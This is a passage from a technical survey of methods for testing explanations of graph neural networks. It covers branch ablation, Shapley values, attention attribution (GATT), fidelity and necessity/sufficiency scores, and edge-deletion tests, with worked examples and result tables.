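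The table gives the average change in the total for the two graphs, and the number of flipped predictions in brackets.

| Ablation | Cycles (weight 0.6) | Paths (weight 0.3) | Stars (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.6 (0) | 0.15 (0) | 0.9 (2) |
| Replace with mean | 0 (0) | 0.15 (0) | 0.9 (2) |
| Swap between the graphs | 0 (0) | 0.3 (0) | 1.8 (2) |

All three ablations act on the product λ(m)z(m), so they give the same results for a network and its rescaled copies. They also take little compute because the branches only have to run once.

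Removing a branch and retraining the network instead tests whether the task can be done without the pattern. Without stars, a new classifier could still separate the two graphs by their path scores (0 for class A, 1 for class B). Without paths or cycles, it could use stars. Retraining would therefore show no loss for any of the three patterns, although the existing network gets both graphs wrong without stars. A chemist who wants to know whether rings are needed to predict mutagenicity should retrain, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular network relies on should not, because retraining produces a different network. Retraining is also noisier, because two networks trained from different random starting values can differ in accuracy even with the same patterns.

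MUTAG has only about 19 test molecules, so counting flipped predictions is a coarse measure of influence. The change in the probability of the originally predicted class is more sensitive. Measuring this change requires no labels, so the tester can add more molecules of the same kind.

### Overlapping families

Removing one pattern at a time can miss influence that several patterns share. Wang and colleagues call overlaps such as that between stars and trees "inevitable", and their screen for duplicates may not help. If the screen works only within each family, the same triangle can enter through the cycle, clique and graphlet branches. If it also works across families, the triangle goes to whichever family the sampler handles first, so the weights would depend partly on sampling order.

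Suppose that the cycle branch and the clique branch each add 1 to the total when a graph contains a triangle, and that the network predicts class A if the total is above 0.5. For a graph with a triangle, the total is 2. Switching off either branch alone lowers the total to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but switching off both lowers it to 0 and changes the prediction. Testing one branch at a time would therefore suggest that neither pattern matters, although the prediction depends entirely on the triangle.

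A threshold of 1.5 produces the opposite error. Switching off either branch now flips the prediction, so each pattern appears to account for the whole prediction, and adding the two effects would count the triangle twice.

On REDDIT-B, where stars have a weight of 0.447 and trees only 0.055, removing both patterns together would be more informative than removing stars alone, because the tree branch may also carry the information about stars. If it does, removing stars alone would understate how much the model relies on star shapes. Seven patterns form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and interpreting every combination separately would be tedious. Shapley values offer a systematic way to combine the results.

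### Shapley values for seven patterns

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's total earnings among the players. For a network, the players can be the patterns. Let v(S) be the model's output when the branches in a set S keep their own values and all others have their mean, minus the output when every branch has its mean. The Shapley value of pattern m is

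φ(m) = Σ [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)] / (7 · C(6, |S|)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other six patterns, |S| is the number of patterns in S, and C(6, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In other words, add the pattern to every possible set of the others, average the changes within each set size, and then average over the sizes.

Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, list four properties that only this formula satisfies:

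- The values add up to v of the full set (efficiency).
- Two players that make the same difference to every set get the same value (symmetry).
- A player that never makes a difference gets zero (dummy).
- If two games are added together, each player's values add up too (additivity).

The weights λ lack the dummy property. The wheel branch has a learned weight of 0.026, but its Shapley value would be 0 if its output were the same for every molecule in MUTAG.

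When the output is a plain sum, a pattern's Shapley value equals the effect of mean replacement. For the A graph in the earlier example, the values are 0 for cycles, −0.15 for paths and 0.9 for stars. They add up to 0.75, the difference between the graph's total of 1.5 and the total of 0.75 with every pattern at its mean.

In the triangle example, the output is 1 if the network detects the triangle and 0 otherwise, with absent branches set to zero. With the threshold at 0.5, adding the cycle branch on its own raises the output by 1, and adding it to the clique branch raises it by 0, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. With the threshold at 1.5, the two changes are 0 and 1, and the average is still 1/2. Shapley values avoid both errors of single ablation, but here they are the same whether the two patterns can replace each other or the model needs both. The two cases differ in their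 interaction term, which is the output with both branches minus the outputs with each one alone. It is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

Seven patterns have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, including the empty one. Once the seven branches have run, each subset needs only a new sum and one pass through the small classifier. For all 188 molecules in MUTAG, that is 24,064 passes, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Retraining a network for every non-empty subset would measure how much the task depends on each pattern, but with ten seeds it would take 1,270 training runs.

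Exact values are much harder to compute when the players are atoms or other nodes. An average molecule in MUTAG has about 18 atoms, so it has 262,144 subsets, and the GNN has to run on every one. An average graph in DD has 284 nodes, which makes the full calculation infeasible. Jena and colleagues describe earlier methods that avoid it. SubgraphX searches over subgraphs and estimates their Shapley values from a limited sample. GraphSVX fits a simpler model to altered graphs but samples too few medium-sized subsets. GNNShap speeds up the sampling with graphics processors, but its result is still an estimate.

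*QGShap* uses a quantum algorithm that reaches an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, whereas ordinary sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε². But *QGShap* first runs the GNN on every subset of nodes, so the speed-up applies only to averaging the results, and the method remains limited to small graphs.

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the limited range of message passing to simplify the calculation. Jena and colleagues explain that distant nodes cannot interact if the pooling and output layers are linear, so most of the terms are zero and an exact calculation becomes feasible for sparse graphs and shallow networks. A non-linear output layer removes this guarantee, so the shortcut wouldn't give exact values for the class probabilities of PXGL-GNN, whose classifier has three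 layers. With only seven patterns as players, though, the shortcut isn't needed.

Shapley values have the same limits as the ablation used to compute them. Setting absent branches to zero instead of their mean would give different values, and many of the 128 combinations of present and absent branches would not occur with real graphs.

### Comparing the weights with measured influence

With a measure of influence in hand, one can check whether λ ranks the patterns correctly. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but it would take only a few steps:

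1. Train the network from several random seeds, for example ten, on each dataset.
2. In every run, compute each pattern's Shapley values on held-out graphs and average their absolute sizes, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the seven weights and the seven influences, and average it over the runs.
4. Shuffle the weights among the patterns and repeat the calculation, to see how high the correlation gets by chance.

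Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, as in the example with cycles, paths and stars. For seven patterns without ties, it equals 1 − D/56, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With so few patterns, high values can easily arise by chance. The correlation from a single run must be at least 0.71 to be higher than that of 95% of random orders.

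Ten runs on one dataset don't provide ten times the evidence, because the same coincidence can recur in every run. For example, cycles might get the top weight each time and happen to have the most influence. A tester should therefore apply the same shuffle to all the runs on a dataset. There are only 5,040 possible orders, so the tester can try them all. Stronger evidence would require finding the same agreement on several datasets.

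A high correlation can also hide an error in the result people care about most, which pattern has the most influence. If the weights swap the two most influential patterns and rank the rest correctly, D is 2 and the correlation is still 0.96. It is worth checking separately how often the pattern with the largest weight also has the largest influence. A random choice would pick the most influential pattern in one case out of seven.

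Even a perfect correlation between pattern weights and influences would be evidence only about the training setup tested, because rescaling the network can put the pattern weights in any order without changing the influences. The comparison would have to be repeated after a change to the architecture, the starting values or the weight decay. Another useful check would be to freeze λ at shuffled values and train the rest of the network. If the influences were similar to those before, the branches would have compensated for the imposed weights, and λ would have little to do with what the model relies on.

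### Attention weights along a computation

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for attention weights on edges. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging an edge's attention over the layers, as earlier comparisons did, mismeasures its influence because the average ignores how often and where the edge enters the computation.

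The GATT method traces the computation back from the node whose class the network predicts. It multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds the results. In an example with a two-layer network, the target is node 27, and node 40 is one of its neighbours. The edge between them is used in both layers. In the first layer, node 27 receives information from node 40 with a weight of 0.9, and it carries this forward through its link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. In the second layer, node 27 also receives information directly from node 40, with a weight of 0.25. Adding the two routes gives 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.475.

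Plain averaging would give this edge a weight of (0.9 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575. The error can be greater for edges further from node 27. An edge that ends at node 40 can affect node 27 only through the first layer, because no layer remains after the second to pass its information on from node 40. Averaging still includes the edge's second-layer weight, which has no effect on the prediction.

To test the scores, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes at random in each of seven networks of papers or web pages. For every edge that could affect a target, they reduced its attention and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They did this before the softmax, so the attention weights still added up to 1 and the model stayed closer to its normal operation. The table gives the correlation between the scores and the fall in probability for two-layer models. GAT is the original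 graph attention network, and GATv2 is a later version in which the ranking of neighbours can depend on the receiving node.

| Dataset | GAT: GATT | GAT: average | GATv2: GATT | GATv2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Citeseer | 0.852 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.079 | 0.055 | −0.059 |
| Cornell | 0.809 | 0.339 | 0.266 | 0.021 |
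| Texas | 0.782 | 0.368 | 0.080 | −0.041 |
| Wisconsin | 0.690 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.056 |

For GAT, the same attention weights indicate influence well when combined along the routes but poorly when averaged. Random scores had correlations close to zero. GATT was also better than averaged attention at identifying the edges whose reduction changed the predicted class, with an AUC on Cora of 0.976 against 0.725.

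The multiplication matters more in deeper networks. When Shin and colleagues counted every appearance of an edge but left out the multiplication along the route, the correlation on Pubmed fell from the full method's 0.881 to 0.768 with two layers, and from 0.849 to 0.420 with three.

The results for GATv2 are much weaker. GATT still beats averaging on every dataset in the table, but with correlations of 0.06 or 0.1, its scores barely track the size of an edge's effect. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the more flexible attention in GATv2. Their test may also contribute, because they describe setting an edge's raw attention score to zero. The softmax turns a raw score of zero into a positive share, so an edge with a negative score would gain attention instead of losing it. The scores did better at predicting changes of class, with an AUC of 0.962 on Cora.

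The correlations in the table are Pearson correlations, which a few extreme edges can dominate. For GAT on Arxiv, the Pearson correlation is 0.779 but the rank correlation is 0.259. GATT evidently identifies some edges with large effects there but doesn't order the rest well. This is a reason to use ranks when comparing λ with influence, and to also report the result for the top pattern.

Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs in which some nodes are infected and the label of every other node is its distance from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation of a label is the path to that infected node. For a three-layer GATv2, GATT separated the edges on the path from the others with an AUC of 0.863, whereas averaged attention had an AUC of 0.472, no better than guessing.

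GATT uses only attention weights and ignores the size of the values sent along each edge. An edge with high attention has no effect if the neighbour's transformed list is all zeros. λ(m) differs from λ(m)z(m) in the same way. The good results for GAT therefore apply to the trained networks tested and may not carry over to others, as GATv2 illustrates.

In PXGL-GNN, each branch enters the sum once, so no correction is needed for routes between a pattern and g. A single bond can enter through four branches, so it is more like an edge in GATT. Its share of the representation is a sum over several routes, so no single λ gives it.

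### Weights on subgraphs for each class

*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) learns weights that are more like λ and measures their influence inside the model. Its network, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs from the dataset by random walks. It then uses a GNN to turn each input graph and each collected subgraph into a list of numbers, and computes their similarity as exp(−d²/2θ²), where d is the distance between the two lists and θ is a constant. Fully connected layers predict the class from the input graph's similarities to all the subgraphs. Liu and colleagues interpret each entry in the last layer's weight matrix as the importance of one subgraph for one class.

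That interpretation is open to the same doubts as λ, and to one more. The experiments use two fully connected layers, and the first mixes the similarities to all the subgraphs. Each entry in the last matrix therefore multiplies a mixture, and the architecture doesn't tie it to a single subgraph.

To test the weights, Liu and colleagues selected the subgraphs whose weights differed most between the classes, which sensibly leaves out any subgraph that counts equally towards both. They then masked the similarities to these subgraphs and measured the fall in the probability of the true class, called Fidelity+ (Fid+). Fidelity− (Fid−) is the fall when all the other similarities are masked instead. If the selected subgraphs are the ones that matter, Fid+ should be high and Fid− low. The table shows the results on MUTAG in percentage points, with half of the subgraphs selected. ProtGNN and PGIB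 are two earlier self-explaining networks that learn typical examples, or prototypes, for each class.

| Model | Fid+ | Fid− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphOracle | 32.80 | 0.06 | 32.74 |
| ProtGNN | 3.89 | 3.40 | 0.50 |
| PGIB | −0.34 | 21.53 | −21.87 |

Liu and colleagues did not include randomly selected subgraphs as a baseline, but for GraphOracle the expected difference between Fid+ and Fid− with a random half selected is zero. Masking a random half is the same as keeping the other half, which is also random, so the two scores would be equal on average. A difference of 32.74 is therefore good evidence that GraphOracle's weights identify similarities that its predictions depend on. With only a quarter of the subgraphs selected, the difference was still 32.20. The differences on the other five datasets were also positive, though on three of them they fell to between 12 and 14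 points with a quarter selected.

PGIB is an example of a model whose learned weights have almost no influence. Masking its top prototypes hardly changed the predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its design, which combines information from the prototypes with a representation of a subgraph taken from the input. The predictions depend mostly on the subgraph representation. PGIB's Fid− stayed near 21.5 however many prototypes they kept, which would make sense if the loss came from masking the subgraph representation. Someone who looked only at the prototype weights could not tell that the predictions depended so little on the prototypes.

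The masking results are stronger evidence for GraphOracle than the pictures of its top subgraphs. All 188 compounds in MUTAG are nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the classes, yet Liu and colleagues count it as a success that the top subgraph for the mutagenic class contains one and the top subgraph for the other class does not. The masking test, however, evaluates the selected subgraphs only as a set, so it does not establish that the weights rank them correctly within the set. Removing the subgraphs one at a time could understate their influence, as it can with pattern families, because they come from random walks and often overlap.

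## Tests that delete or keep parts of the input graph

A tester can delete part of the input graph, run the unchanged network again and compare the two outputs. This works for any GNN and any explanation that marks part of a graph, whereas switching off a branch requires a network with a branch for each pattern, which most GNNs lack.

### Four scores on a small graph

Suppose a network sorts graphs into classes A and B. It gives class A a probability of 0.90 for a graph with five edges, which form a triangle (a–b, b–c, a–c) with a tail (c–d, d–e). An explainer marks the triangle as the reason. Deleting the triangle's edges lowers the probability of A to 0.30, while keeping only those edges gives 0.80. These three probabilities are enough to calculate the usual scores.

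Fid+ and Fid− apply to the input graph much as they did inside GraphOracle. Fid+ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the tester deletes the explanation subgraph, here 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A high value indicates that the subgraph is necessary for the prediction. Fid− is the drop when the tester keeps only that subgraph, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A low value indicates that the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction.

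The unfaithfulness score also tests sufficiency, but it compares the probabilities of all classes. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives it as

U = 1 − exp(−KL), with KL = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)),

where p(c) is the probability of class c for the whole graph and q(c) is its probability for the explanation subgraph. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the triangle it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037, so U is 0.036.

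Tan and colleagues' tests use only the predicted class. Their probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs for which the explanation subgraph alone gets the same prediction as the whole graph. Their probability of necessity (PN) is the share for which deleting the subgraph changes the prediction. The triangle passes both tests because the network still predicts A from the triangle alone and predicts B without it.

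The table adds two other explanations of the same prediction, one much too small and one much too large.

| Explanation | Probability of A if deleted | Probability of A if kept alone | Fid+ | Fid− | U | Passes PN | Passes PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a–b | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 | yes | no |
| Triangle | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| Whole graph | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

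The whole graph does at least as well as the triangle on every score, although it is useless as an explanation. Combining the scores into the characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, doesn't help, because the triangle gets 0.72 and the whole graph gets 0.79. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns of this bias in Fid−, which can be low for an explanation full of redundant edges. A common remedy is to compare only explanations of the same size, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does.

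Real explainers can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. Tan and colleagues selected 2,301 molecules, including mutagenic ones that contain nitrobenzene and non-mutagenic ones that do not. They compared several explainers on the fifth of these molecules held out from training. CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges whose deletion changes the prediction, and CF² is their own method.

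| Explainer | PN (%) | PS (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.79 | 97.44 | 82.67 | 15.00 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.26 | 7.48 | 13.88 | 7.72 |
| CF² | 97.44 | 100.00 | 98.70 | 14.95 |

CF-GNNExplainer's subgraphs are almost always necessary but almost never sufficient. The harmonic mean of PN and PS stays close to the lower score, so CF-GNNExplainer's is low. CF² has an advantage in this comparison because it fits its masks to the same two conditions that PN and PS check.

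Tan and colleagues also checked the harmonic mean against known motifs. On three datasets, it ranked four explainers in the same order as their agreement with the motifs did. On any one dataset, the two orders would match by chance 1 time in 24. The check is also valid only if the networks learned to use the motifs, which high accuracy does not guarantee.

The names PN and PS come from causal inference, where they refer to the probability that one event causes another. Here they are only the shares of graphs that pass a deletion test. *RACE* (2026), a method for graphs with several types of edge, reports the same yes-or-no results but explicitly does not present them as causal probabilities.

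### Different scores under the same names

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* uses Fid+ for deleting the explanation and Fid− for keeping only the explanation, but other papers define them differently. Jena and colleagues define Fid+ as the probability with only the top nodes kept, minus the probability for the whole graph. Their Fid− is the fall in probability when the top nodes are removed. For the triangle, these formulas give a Fid+ of −0.10 and a Fid− of 0.60, where the usual formulas give 0.60 and 0.10. A reader who expected the usual definitions would mistake a good explanation for a bad one. Jena and colleagues also want Fid− to be low because removing important nodes should change the prediction substantially, but under their formula a substantial fall makes Fid− high.

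*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) likewise describes Fidelity+ as starting from nothing and adding the top-ranked features, and Fidelity− as removing edges in order of importance.

Tests with the same name can perform different operations. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, sets the features of important nodes to zero but keeps their edges, because removing nodes would change the structure too much. That test can miss a network's reliance on shape, since zeroing the features of the atoms in a ring leaves the ring intact. *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures changes in the probability of the true class instead of the predicted one. Because it uses absolute changes, the choice of class makes no difference when there are two classes, but it can matter when there are three or more.

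### What deleting an edge does to the network

Deleting an edge can mean either of two operations, which Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero.

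For example, a node might average the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its three neighbours. If the tester structurally deletes the first two edges, only the third message remains and the average is 9. If the tester suppresses the first two messages instead, the node averages 0, 0 and 9 and gets 3. A node that sums its messages would get 9 in both cases.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations are equivalent for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which add up unweighted messages. The operations can differ for graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which scale each message by the numbers of neighbours at both ends, and for attention networks, which redistribute the attention of deleted neighbours among the remaining ones.

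To see whether this matters in trained networks, they ranked edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients, one built for each operation, and tested both rankings with both operations. For GINs, the two operations gave the same results to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets. For GCNs and GATv2, each ranking beat the other when the test used the operation it was built for, in nine of the 11 combinations of network and dataset tested. A comparison between two explainers can therefore depend on which one matches the operation used in the tester's software.

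Software usually stores an undirected edge as two arcs, one for each direction. If the tester deletes only one arc, messages still flow the other way. Ranking and deleting both arcs together raised the count from nine of the 11 combinations to all 11. For molecules, it makes sense to count and delete whole bonds.

### A common template for the scores

Azzolin and colleagues show that all these scores follow one template with two choices. One is the set of changes that the tester allows, with a probability for each. The other is a divergence d, which measures how far the output moves. For an input graph G and an explanation subgraph R,

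Suf(R) = average of d(output for G, output for G′), where G′ keeps R and changes the complement,

Nec(R) = average of d(output for G, output for G′), where G′ keeps the complement and changes R.

A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec. The table shows how the usual scores fit this template, including robust fidelity (RFid), a variant from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that deletes a random subset of the edges.

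| Score | Requirement | Allowed changes | Measure of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | set the complement's features to zero | KL divergence |
| Fid− | sufficiency | delete the complement | probability of the predicted class |
| RFid− | sufficiency | delete random edges of the complement | probability of the predicted class |
| PS | sufficiency | delete the complement | whether the predicted class stays the same |
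| Fid+ | necessity | delete the explanation | probability of the predicted class |
| RFid+ | necessity | delete random edges of the explanation | probability of the predicted class |
| PN | necessity | delete the explanation | whether the predicted class changes |

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two scores of this kind can disagree as much as the scale allows (their Proposition 1). Suppose an explanation is perfectly sufficient under one set of changes, so that Suf is zero. If some other graph also contains the explanation but gets a completely different output, a second tester can put all the probability on that graph, which makes Suf as large as d can be. The argument for necessity is similar.

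A network might predict "mutagenic" for any molecule with a nitro group, unless the molecule also contains some blocking group. If a molecule has a nitro group and no blocking group, deleting atoms and bonds from the rest of the molecule will never change the prediction, so the nitro group seems perfectly sufficient. But replacing the rest of the molecule with parts of other molecules that include the blocking group will change the prediction every time.

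The proposition shows that such cases can exist but not that they are common, and its proof allows a test with only one altered graph, which no researcher would choose. Azzolin and colleagues reply that the scores used in practice differ almost entirely in the changes they allow, so large disagreements are a practical risk. They give the example of a bank that has to certify its explanations. If the bank is allowed to keep the test settings secret, it can pick changes under which its explanations happen to pass.

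Their experiment on the Motif2 dataset indicates how large the problem is. Each graph joins a base, such as a ladder or a wheel, to a small motif that determines the label. They tested explanations from GSAT, LECI and CIGA. The last two are networks designed to rely only on parts of the graph that predict the label in every setting. One test either replaced the complement with another graph's or deleted random edges from it, and the other only deleted edges. The table gives the mean sufficiency and standard deviation over five training runs, on a scale where 100 is best.

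| Bases of the test graphs | Allowed changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | replace or delete | 81 ± 3 | 78 ± 1 | 65 ± 7 |
| Same as in training | delete only | 82 ± 3 | 84 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 |
| New | replace or delete | 83 ± 6 | 76 ± 2 | 85 ± 9 |
| New | delete only | 88 ± 6 | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |

The choice of test changes the top-scoring method for both kinds of base, from LECI to GSAT and from CIGA to LECI. But the top two are only two or three points apart in each row, which is within the variation between runs, so these reversals are weak evidence. CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is larger, but that comparison also changes the graphs being explained. On another dataset, CMNIST, CIGA's scores ranged from 30 to 45 across the four conditions while the ranking stayed the same, so the test evidently affects scores even when it doesn't change the ranking.

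### Necessity scores that ignore irrelevant edges

In the small example, Fid+ didn't penalise the whole graph for including the tail. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this defect is general (Proposition 2). If an explanation already contains every edge that matters, adding edges with no effect on the output leaves Fid+, PN and RFid+ unchanged.

They illustrate it with a line of nodes, u1 ← u2 ← … ← un, and a one-layer network that classifies u1. With one layer, u1 receives a message only from u2, so the ideal explanation is the single edge between them, and a bad explanation is the entire line. Deleting either explanation leaves u1 with no incoming messages, so Fid+ and PN are the same for both. RFid+ deletes each edge of the explanation independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.3, the edge from u2 to u1 is deleted in 30% of the trials, regardless of how many other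 edges the explanation contains.

Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. If r of the explanation's n edges matter, the chance of hitting at least one of them is

1 − C(n − r, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b edges from n. This chance falls as irrelevant edges are added (Proposition 3). In the line graph with b = 1, it is 1 for the ideal explanation and 1/100 for an explanation with 100 edges.

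The number of edges the tester deletes, b, must not depend on the explanation or the graph. Azzolin and colleagues consider an explanation with two edges, one of which matters, and suppose that b is 10% of the graph's edges. If the graph has 10 edges, the tester deletes one edge of the explanation and has a 50% chance of picking the one that matters. If the graph has 20 edges, the tester deletes both, so it always removes the one that matters, although the explanation is the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

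In the triangle example, deleting any one triangle edge lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.35. Suppose deleting either tail edge lowers it only to 0.88. With b = 1, the triangle scores 0.55. The whole graph scores (3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.02)/5 = 0.34, so it no longer has the highest score.

Azzolin and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first with the top 30% of edges as the explanation and then with the top 90%. Higher scores indicate greater necessity.

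| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

RFid+ is slightly better for the explanation that is three times as large, while the fixed-budget score is worse. How much worse depends on the budget b, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text gives 30% of the average graph size, and an appendix gives 5% for all experiments. At 30%, the test would delete all of a typical small explanation but only a third of a typical large one, which alone would produce a big difference in score. Larger explanations also got lower scores in further runs with budgets of 3%, 5% and 10%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which value is correct.

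An explanation can still get a low fixed-budget score when all its edges are relevant. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and the network needs only one, deleting a single bond from an explanation made up entirely of nitro groups may have no effect. The single edge a–b scores 0.55, the same as the triangle, so the tester still needs a separate test of sufficiency.

### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

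Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfect faithfulness is a pointless goal when explaining injective GNNs, a large class of networks that give different outputs for different inputs (Proposition 4). When such a network classifies a graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. If the network has L layers and classifies a single node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within L steps of that node.

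If an explanation leaves out any edge that can send information to the output, deleting that edge changes the output at least slightly, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. In the small example, deleting part of the tail moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, which is enough to disqualify the triangle. An explanation that includes everything is strictly faithful, because nothing outside it is left to change and every change to it affects the output. But that explanation would be the same for any weights the network could have learned, so it gives no information about what the network learned.

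The theorem's main premise is injectivity, but no ordinary message-passing GNN is injective on all graphs. If all nodes have the same features, for example, such a network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has two identical neighbours in both. This failure does not exempt smaller explanations from the theorem's conclusion, because the proof only needs deletions to change the output, and deleting edges cannot turn a ring of six into two triangles.

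Other failures are more relevant. A node that averages its messages gets the same result from two identical neighbours as from one, so deleting one of them may change nothing. ReLU can also turn different negative numbers into the same zero. PXGL-GNN takes averages and only processes the subgraphs it has sampled, so bonds outside the sample have no direct effect. Azzolin and colleagues mention doubts about whether training can produce an injective GNN.

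The theorem applies to changes in probability, however small, but not to changes in the predicted class. If the network in the example predicts A for every graph that contains the triangle, the triangle is strictly sufficient for the class. The theorem also covers only deletions and changes to existing features. If the tester can add nodes and edges too, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because an added pattern could always shift the prediction towards the other class. In principle, the theorem need not apply to self-explaining GNNs, because their classifiers are supposed to receive only the selected subgraph.

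Azzolin and colleagues note that an explanation can still be informative if it is faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. The triangle preserves the probability of A to within 0.10 with three of the five edges, and whether it does so depends on what the network has learned. A tester who makes such a claim should state the size of the explanation, the allowed changes and the largest acceptable change in the output. A tolerance of 0.01 will require a larger subgraph than a tolerance of 0.10.

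### Earlier bounds on unfaithfulness

Before this result, researchers had tried to limit unfaithfulness mathematically. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, considered a node together with slightly altered copies of it. They defined unfaithfulness as the average distance between the network's output with the full neighbourhood and its output with only the parts that the explanation keeps. They proved that it is at most

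γ · (1 + K)/K · ‖Δ‖,

where K is the number of nodes in the set, Δ is the change in the node's representation when the network loses the parts outside the explanation, and γ grows with the size of the network's weights. The bound is small if those parts barely affect the representation. With large weights it may be no use, because two sets of class probabilities can never be further apart than √2, about 1.41, and a bound above that excludes nothing.

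In their experiments on nine datasets, explanations made of randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as those from established methods, and sometimes more so. This is a more serious problem for explainers than the theorem.

In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved a lower bound on the unfaithfulness of subgraph explanations. To measure unfaithfulness, they slightly perturb the features and edge weights of both the whole graph and the explanation subgraph, then average the squared difference between the two resulting changes in output. The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so the score is at least the square of the average difference between the two changes.

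The minimum is zero if the two outputs change by the same amount on average, so the theorem does not show that every subgraph explanation is unfaithful. The measure also differs from Fid−. If the subgraph's output were always 0.3 below the whole graph's, the two would change by the same amount and this measure would be zero, a perfect score, while Fid− would be 0.3.

### Deleting a pattern family

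To apply these tests to a pattern weight, the explanation subgraph has to consist of the pattern's occurrences. For the weight of 0.654 on cycles, the tester would measure how much the prediction changes when a molecule loses its rings. Any deletion damages the molecule, so the result needs to be compared with deletions that leave the rings alone. A suitable procedure has four steps:

1. Find every occurrence of the pattern in each test graph, not only the ten that PXGL-GNN samples.
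2. Delete the fewest edges that eliminate all of them, and record the change in the probability of the predicted class. If several choices are possible, average over them.
3. Delete the same number of edges at random from elsewhere in the graph, many times over, and average the change.
4. Subtract the second result from the first, and average over the graphs that contain the pattern.

The third step has a precedent in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, which compared explainers with random edge scores at equal explanation sizes. Most explainers did better than random scores, but a few did worse on some datasets.

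In the triangle example, deleting one edge of the triangle breaks it and lowers the probability by 0.55. Deleting one tail edge lowers the probability by 0.02, so the excess effect is 0.53. If the tester drew the random deletions from all five edges, three in five would also break the triangle. The average random effect would then be 0.34 and the excess only 0.21, so the control deletions should avoid the pattern's edges.

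With real molecules, a good control can be hard to find. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, not counting those to hydrogen, with six in the ring and three in or next to the nitro group. Deleting one ring bond eliminates the ring, but every bond available as a control involves the nitro group, which may itself drive the prediction. More generally, deleting one ring edge leaves a connected graph in one piece, while deleting an edge that belongs to no ring always splits it. Such a control therefore matches the number of deleted edges but not their effect on the structure.

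Some pattern families cannot be tested by deletion. A single bond counts as a clique, a path, a tree and a graphlet, so the tester could remove any of these families only by deleting every edge. The tester could set a minimum size, such as cliques of at least three atoms, but that would test a different pattern from the one that was weighted.

If a deletion leaves a molecule with no rings, PXGL-GNN's cycle branch has nothing to average, and the tester has to decide whether to replace its output with zero or with a mean. Deleting a bond can also change which subgraphs the network samples from the rest of the molecule, so the change in output may partly reflect a different sample. To reduce this effect, the tester should repeat the sampling for both the intact and the altered graph and average the results.

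Deleting rings from the input and switching off the cycle branch can give different results for the same network, because opening a ring also changes the paths, trees and graphlets that the other branches receive. If deleting rings has a large excess effect but switching off the cycle branch has almost none, the network may be detecting rings through its other branches, in which case the weight on cycles would not explain why the network relies on rings.

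## Deletion tests and graphs unlike the training data
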